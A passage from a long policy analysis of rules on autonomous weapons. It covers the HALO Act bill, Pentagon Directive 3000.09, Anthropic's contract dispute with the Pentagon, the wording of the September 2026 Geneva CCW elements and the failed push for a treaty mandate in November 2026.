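The clause on lost communications matters most for drones like those in Ukraine. If the link fails, an unmanned weapon may not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone already locked on to one truck could finish its attack. The clause seems to forbid a drone to start searching on its own, but it lists "general classes or specific types of targets" among the things an operator might have selected. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that an operator who chose "military trucks" before launch had selected every truck the drone later finds. Someone could also argue that a drone built without a radio, such as the Russian V2U, never loses communications. Both gaps would close if the clause allowed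 a drone without a working link to attack only the particular object or group that a person has selected.

The bill would require each weapon system to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for later reviews to check whether an attack complied with the rules. These records would cover much of what investigators would need after an attack like Kunduz by an autonomous weapon. The bill doesn't require the records to survive the weapon's explosion, and it gives no outside body the right to read them. It would, however, require a report to Congress twice a year on significant uses of military AI, including incidents that harmed civilians.

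The bill exempts defences against incoming rockets and missiles if a person has no time to authorise each interception and no death is reasonably foreseeable. The second condition would probably have excluded Patriot in 2003, when thousands of friendly aircraft were flying through the same airspace. The exemption also separately lists "unmanned aircraft systems". Read literally, this exempts drones themselves, though the drafters probably meant defences against them.

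The bill also exempts systems that aren't weapons and software with the "sole purpose and outcome" of identifying potential targets. Most of the bill would therefore not apply to Maven or to software like Lavender, although the reports to Congress would cover such software.

Some of the smaller differences from the directive would also matter in practice:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act |
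|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons that skip senior review | Those not intended to work autonomously | Those not able to work autonomously |
| Urgent military need | The deputy secretary can waive the review | No waiver |
| Supervised defences near cities | No senior review | Senior review, unless the missile-defence exemption applies |
| Tests | Realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts | The same, plus realistic civilian behaviour |
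| Review of training and procedures | Periodic | Every quarter |
| Failures in service | Monitoring by the service that owns the weapon | The same, plus a central register |

Changing "intended" to "able" in the table's first row would extend the rule to weapons that differ from a searching drone only in how their users promise to use them. It would also add a lot of reviews. An administration that wants rapid deployment will resist the change.

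### The dispute with Anthropic

A company can also try to set limits through its contracts. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use its model Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input, or to spy on Americans. On 9 January, Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon took action against Anthropic in February and March. A Carnegie Endowment podcast that spring described a court battle over who would control military AI.

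The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a commander can't plan a mission around software that the supplier might switch off halfway through. But a supplier may know better than its customer what a model can't do reliably, and companies commonly refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe. A contractual promise about how a model will be used also doesn't by itself give the supplier a way to turn it off.

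No American law specifically forbids a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and Directive 3000.09 allows one after review. The Pentagon could therefore keep to "any lawful use" and still do what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

Anthropic's condition would not have affected the best-known military use of Claude, which was reportedly suggesting targets in the war with Iran for people to approve.

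Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position presidential policy, whatever the outcome in court. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also requires them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Waivers are possible for up to a year at a time.

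Other suppliers have been more accommodating. In April, Google signed a classified agreement that allows "any lawful government purpose", along with some restrictive language, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fudan University. Using several suppliers at once also makes it harder for any one of them to enforce its own rules, according to the Fudan analysis. A supplier's limit is a poor substitute for a law because the customer can change supplier. Such a limit did, however, make the Pentagon state publicly that it would not accept a contractual ban on such weapons.

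### Judgment or control

The United States has also preferred "judgment" to "control" in the Geneva talks. The best argument for this is that control over a machine doesn't ensure a good decision. Captain Rogers had complete control of his missiles when he shot down an airliner, and the gunship crew in Kunduz could have stopped firing at any moment. A commander might do better with a well-tested weapon that attacks the right tank on its own than with one a tired operator steers into the wrong truck. On this view, a weapon should be judged by whether it carries out a lawful intention, and the directive accordingly refers repeatedly to what commanders and operators intend.

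This is a good reason not to require manual control, but Article 36's conditions don't require it either. A person needs information to form a sound intention, so anyone who takes human judgment seriously should be willing to specify what the person judging must know. The directive does this in some detail for the weapon but hardly at all for the target area.

Supporters of the American wording also argue that the right amount of human involvement varies too much for a fixed standard. A ship under missile attack doesn't have time for a person to approve each interception, while a drone crew watching a parked car usually does. That's true, and several of the rival lists from 2013 onwards allow for it. A British policy document quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, combines the two ideas by calling for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". A government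 could set a minimum for every attack, such as requiring operators to know what else in the area the weapon might mistake for a target, and vary the other requirements.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. This is a stronger argument against technical rules than against rules about what people must do. A particular kind of image-recognition test may become outdated, but requiring somebody to look at recent evidence before an attack on a building would have been as useful in 1988 as in 2026.

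Rounds also said that the policy has to take account of what adversaries are developing. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Schogol of Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want AI to replace humans in ways that the US military does not. If the delay from a human check means losing the battle, a commander may reasonably see the check as a danger to the people the army is protecting. But the length of the delay depends on the check, and recording who launched a drone and how old their information was would take only a few seconds.

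Major Jason DiNapoli, a US military officer, prefers "meaningful human control" to the existing wording. In a Georgetown law journal article, he argues for such control in the Pentagon's use of AI generally, not only in weapons (DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*). Horowitz defends the directive's flexibility, but he also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions to use force into law.

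The Pentagon's statements make it harder to argue that such a law would be a burden. If a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", as its official told NOTUS, then requiring a person to approve each attack on anything other than an incoming missile or drone would not change what American forces do today. It would only prevent them from attacking without that approval in the future. If the Pentagon wants to keep that option, officials could say so and explain which attacks they would eventually leave to a machine.

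## The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026

Congress can bind only American forces. Rules for every army would need a treaty, and governments have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states can block a text. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States did not block it, and neither did Austria, which had wanted much more.

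The elements are not binding by themselves. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), called them a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. AFP dated the agreement to Saturday 5 September, presumably because the chair had stopped the clock on Friday evening so that delegates could keep negotiating.

### How "meaningful" disappeared

The CCW's members first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks the same year. Ten years later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration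 or a collection of good practice, so states that opposed a treaty could join the drafting without conceding anything.

From 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" as delegations commented. By 2025 it contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the Americans' preferred noun, "judgement", with the campaigners' "control". "Context-appropriate" is weaker than the "meaningful" it replaced, because meaningful control has to reach some minimum, while the appropriate amount in a given context might be very small.

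Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions that In den Bosch put to delegations in 2025 about this difficulty. He asked whether the phrase accepted that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If it does, a commander who sets a drone's search area may already have exercised control over everything it hits in the next few hours. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control is necessary, and when.

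The December 2025 draft from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), *Rolling text* (2025), leaves both questions open. Under this draft, context-appropriate judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes how the revision moved this requirement into the part of the draft that contains the prohibitions. The move made the requirement more prominent, but control was still only a means of complying with the law. A government convinced that its weapon complied reliably on its own could argue that it needed hardly any control.

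The wording seems to have changed again before adoption. When In den Bosch presented the adopted report to diplomats preparing for the CCW's Review Conference, he described a requirement of control and human judgement, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye used the same word order on the evening of the adoption. Neither said "context-appropriate". In the new order, "human" clearly describes the judgement but perhaps no longer the control. A state could then say that a boundary programmed into the drone supplies the control, and that an officer supplied the judgement at launch.

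Some participants kept using the old phrase to the end. In the last week, Mexico argued that predictable, explainable and traceable systems were the basis for meaningful human control. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

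Earlier drafts required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", may be looser. In a network of sensors and computers, the parts that identify a target, confirm it and fire can change from one hour to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance what belongs to the weapon. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase kept the same meaning and only replaced a term they understood in different ways. Sari doubts this, and points out that states might have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon.

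Even the looser wording would not cover the use of Lavender that Israeli officers described, because people approved each name and dropped the bombs. Paragraph 25 sets no standard for how much those people must know.

The Geneva wording is stricter than the Pentagon's in one respect. American policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only targets they have selected. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said that the definition in paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by advertising a drone that can search for targets as one that only locks on.

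The reference to loss of life is a compromise. Israel and Greece wanted the definition to mention lethal force. Belgium objected that this might exclude weapons with no inherently lethal capability, and said that accepting the word "lethal" was already a major concession. Canada and Denmark preferred plain "force". A separate subparagraph keeps a system that can kill within the definition even when someone uses it to wreck a radar or injure people without killing them, so the compromise probably excludes only weapons that could never kill.

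### A "specific group of targets"

The hardest argument over paragraph 25 was about how precisely a person must choose a target before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. The first sentence of subparagraph A keeps a system in the definition even if a person has set the characteristics of its potential targets. The second sentence excludes a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets".

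Norway explained how it understood the distinction on 1 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because its members are together in one place at one time, even if nobody has picked out each tank. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a group just because they are all enemy fighters.

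In den Bosch recorded a similar understanding on the last evening. Under it, a specific group is one that the people behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects in it to attack, the system remains an autonomous weapon. He invited comments, and no delegation objected at that sitting.

Suppose a commander can give a drone one of three orders: hit that truck, hit one of the five tanks beside the bridge, or hit any tank in the valley. Only the last order makes it an autonomous weapon in this sense. This line is reasonable because it depends on whether somebody has looked at the things that may be destroyed. It also avoids a gap in the HALO Act, which might let a general choice of "military trucks" count as selecting each truck.

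It is less helpful when targets move. Under Norway's reading, the drone swarm in the earlier example would presumably become an autonomous weapon once the tanks scattered, because they would no longer be together. The statement by In den Bosch doesn't cover that case. He had earlier proposed that people should also have to determine the moment of engagement, which would have limited how long a choice stays valid. The United States suggested "timing of attack" instead, and the United Kingdom preferred the "circumstances" of the engagement.

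Israel opposed the condition, arguing that the critical human judgement is complete once a person has chosen the target. China objected on technical grounds that armies have used weapons set off by their targets since the First World War, and nobody can fix in advance the moment when these go off. It said the condition would therefore classify many simple weapons as autonomous. Singapore added that a commander can set limits on a mission but can't determine the weather or what the enemy will do, and proposed that people should take the anticipated circumstances into account.

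These are good objections to requiring an exact moment, but Singapore's wording would have met them and still required someone to think about time. The understanding that In den Bosch recorded contains no time limit, so a state could argue that a formation it identified at dawn is still a specific group at dusk. In the earlier example of five parked trucks, there was an 83% chance that they had left within five hours.

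The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a weapon's capability decides whether it meets the definition. The same drone might count as an autonomous weapon when it searches a valley but not when its operator picks one truck. That makes sense for rules on how to use weapons, but rules on testing have to apply before anybody knows what order the drone will receive. The safest reading is that a state must test a drone as an autonomous weapon if the drone is able to search, however the state plans to use it.

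### What became of the three conditions

The December draft describes human control in more detail than any American rule on autonomous weapons. In den Bosch outlined the adopted version in September, and delegations commented on many of its clauses by number during the last week, according to another transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The table compares the December clauses with those descriptions and comments, which give the sense of the later clauses but not their wording.

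| Condition | Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Anticipated effects | Nobody may use a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | The chair described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Information | Training | States should train commanders and operators in what the weapon can and cannot do | Britain wanted training for the whole chain of command, and for operators in particular |
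| Positive action | Limits on targets, area, time and number of engagements | States should ensure that users can anticipate and control the effects, including through such limits | The chair said that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control, without listing the limits |
| Positive action | Changes to mission parameters | The system should not be able to change them significantly without a human | A clause survives as paragraph 36D, which Türkiye reads as allowing autonomous action within parameters that a human has authorised |
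| Positive action | Deactivation | People should be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it should destroy or disable itself | The chair's outline did not mention it |
| Accountability | Individuals | States must ensure that individuals are accountable, through a responsible chain of command | Ukraine wanted the clause to refer clearly to the use of the weapons |
| Accountability | Investigation | States must have effective internal ways to investigate and report possible violations, and to act on them | Peru would have accepted dropping "internal"; Mozambique wanted each state to decide how |

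The text became weaker in the last days before its adoption. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought in last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost. UNODA's list dates the revised draft report to 3 September, one day before the adoption. The paragraph numbering supports Austria's complaint. In July the elements ran to at least paragraph 48, with legal reviews in paragraph 39. When Türkiye spoke on the last evening, legal reviews were in paragraph 37 and the recommendations, which follow the elements, were in paragraph 46, so at least three paragraphs had been removed or merged with others.

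Journalists described the result in similar terms. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, reported that the text had lost its wording on human control and on protection. The Spanish report *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) concluded that the text defines autonomous weapons but weakens control over them. The removal of "context-appropriate" fits these accounts, though it might be the smallest loss, since the term never guaranteed much.

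Even in the December draft, states "must" ensure accountability and investigate incidents, but only "should" limit a weapon's targets, keep its mission from changing, provide a way to stop it and train the people who use it. A state could therefore most easily decline the measures that would make a commander well informed before an attack.

The draft also gave no figures for the limits. A commander could limit everything on the list by restricting a weapon to trucks, one province, 30 days and 500 engagements. That would be acceptable only if those responsible could "adequately" anticipate and control the effects. This requirement comes close to Article 36's condition on information, because nobody could foresee what a drone would meet in a province over a month. But people would need to know only what the weapon will do in general, not who is living beside a particular target or why the software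 chose that target.

A further clause would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". A drone searching for targets over a supply road could easily stay within a perimeter, but it would have difficulty attacking only military objects because many of the vehicles there could be civilian. The clause on stopping a weapon joined its requirements with "and/or", so a drone without a radio would satisfy it by self-destructing after two hours, even though nobody could call the drone back if a bus appeared.

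### Predictable, explainable, traceable

The July draft required that people be able to understand more about the machine than the December draft had, which caused one of the longest disputes of the final week. One clause required systems to be predictable and reliable, and their workings to be explainable and traceable. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that some of them had problems with these terms while others considered them a crucial condition for lawful use. He asked them to discuss the ideas behind the words rather than whether to delete the clause.

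Australia, France and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of the adjectives. This was sensible, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it left each state to decide how much was sufficient. Ukraine, which uses AI-guided drones in large numbers, supported the requirement. Its delegate argued that any responsible user or commander must want a reliable and predictable weapon, and that tests should reproduce the real circumstances of use. Ukraine's support carries weight because it has experience of war and perhaps the most urgent need for such weapons.

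The United Kingdom wanted to drop "traceable" because its delegate thought "explainable" covered the meaning well enough. Engineers call a system traceable if someone can reconstruct which data and logic led to an output. The difference matters for accountability because an explanation on a display may satisfy an operator, but an investigator also needs the original images and the software version, which only a traceable system will have kept.

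The drafts still treated investigation as an internal matter, so an army would examine its own attacks, as the US military did after Kunduz and Kabul. The December draft would not have obliged it to publish the findings, compensate survivors or name the officer who approved a launch. Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate restates customary law and is not purely an internal matter. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which would at least have left room for others to investigate.

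### No human act for each attack

The December draft does not require a person to act before every attack. It lists the number of engagements that a weapon may "undertake autonomously" among the things to limit, which makes sense only if there may be several. The draft does require a human to assess the legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but a human could make that assessment once, before launch.

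The chair's account of the adopted text does not suggest that the negotiators added a stricter rule in September. One would have been hard to fit in, because paragraph 25 covers weapons that engage targets without human intervention, and requiring a human act before each engagement would ban almost all of them. The negotiators could still have required a new human act for each attack and specified how much one attack may include, as Article 36 had in effect asked since 2013. On that point the drafts rely on existing law, which does not define where an attack ends.

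To prevent such a rule from being read into the text, Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law (IHL), and do not require constant, direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use. It also understands paragraph 36D to permit a weapon to protect itself and navigate within parameters that a person has approved. Letting a drone change its route to avoid a thunderstorm is harmless, but "self-protection" could be dangerous if it means that a drone may fire at whatever seems to threaten it.

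The statement also addresses the word "must", which in Türkiye's view reflects only obligations that a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that the text obliges it to carry out the Protocol's weapons reviews or that the text shows what customary law requires of all states. It added that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data, an understandable concern for a country whose companies export armed drones.

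Türkiye's statement cannot change what 127 other states agreed to. But it described the condition for Türkiye's consent, in a process that required every state's consent, and a lawyer who later claims that the text created a new duty of human control will have to account for it. The chair's understanding of a "specific group of targets" has more weight because he recorded it on behalf of the whole group as the basis on which it had negotiated.

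### What governments and humanitarian organisations wanted

Russia welcomed the adopted report, but its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that there are no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions. Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. They might, if commanders used them more carefully than existing weapons. But the case of the drone that Ukrainian investigators say was programmed to search a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia does not support leaving the methods of control to each army.

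The United States likewise opposes a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient. During the drafting it concentrated on making the text more precise. Besides its wording on the timing of attacks, it proposed changes to the paragraphs on civilians and on automation bias, which the British delegate thought made the text clearer. The administration's own directive permits autonomous weapons after review, so it had little reason to accept a treaty that might prohibit some of them. It could accept elements that any state may read as a restatement of existing law.

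The argument that existing law is enough has some force, because distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to anyone who launches a drone, and a treaty cannot make an army obey rules that it ignores today. But the existing rules do not settle how long a launch decision stays valid, how many strikes it may cover or how well a commander must know the software's errors. Austria's delegate warned that without legal clarity, a multitude of national interpretations would undermine the law. Austria therefore wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a binding protocol. It thought that another round of discussion would not resolve what the last week had left open.

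The ICRC wanted stronger content as well as legal force. In a paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) defended paragraph 25 as the foundation for everything after it and urged states not to narrow it. It particularly stressed the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate. In a separate paper on what a binding instrument should contain, the ICRC (2026) also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for limiting the targets of all others to objects that are military by nature.

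That restriction would do more to satisfy the condition on information than any clause in the December draft. A tank is military by nature, so its appearance is good evidence that it is a lawful target. A school, a fuel lorry or a house becomes a military objective only because of how somebody is using it, which a camera usually can't establish. Under the ICRC's rule, a searching drone could attack tanks but not civilian lorries suspected of carrying ammunition. Armies would lose the ability to use searching drones against grocery vans that an enemy uses to move shells, but they could still attack the vans with a drone whose operator had chosen each one.

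The ban on targeting people follows from the same reasoning, since a person's shape and movements do not show whether they are a fighter, or whether a fighter is trying to surrender. This ban would be harder to negotiate because infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine, and an army short of soldiers will want machines that can stop an assault on foot.

Human Rights Watch (2026) took a more tactical line in the final week, urging states to adopt the July draft as it stood or strengthen it. It said anything less would undo progress made over 12 years of talks. It most wanted to keep paragraph 36 of that draft, on the need for a human role. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) conceded that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but judged it sufficient for starting negotiations. The change in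 tone makes sense, because once states had adopted the text, rejecting it would have helped only those who wanted no treaty.

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By the day of the adoption, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries that held this view.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Governments disagreed on the second recommendation. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, and more than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse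 in Geneva* (2026).

The attempt failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. The Guardian attributed this to Russian objections, while the headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both the United States and Russia. An objection from either country would have been enough to block the attempt. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that, as the Guardian pointed out, might have no legal force.

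The expert group will continue drafting until 2028. It will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The article dates the decision to 20 November, the day the conference was due to end.

"Collapse" fairly describes the attempt to get a treaty mandate but is too strong for the talks as a whole. The 2023 mandate was for experts to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is for states to elaborate the instrument itself. This is a small step forward after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Supporters of a treaty have more time to improve the wording but no new way to make it binding. If the experts also need consensus to recommend that the instrument be legally binding, a state that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block that recommendation in 2028.

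The Guardian also reported that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This leaves out a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, but that protocol mostly concerns clearing unexploded shells and bombs after the fighting and does not restrict what armies may fire.

States that are tired of waiting could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, suggest that many states would join them. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up further consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a follow-up resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United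 States joined Russia among the five opponents.

A treaty made without Russia and the United States could include rules that the September text lacks, such as a limit on how long a launch decision stays valid or a ban on targeting people. But it would not bind the armies of countries that did not join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, although the United States restricted its own use of mines for many years. Supporters of a separate treaty have to decide whether stricter rules for perhaps 100 countries would protect more people than weaker rules that Russia and the United States might accept in 2028.
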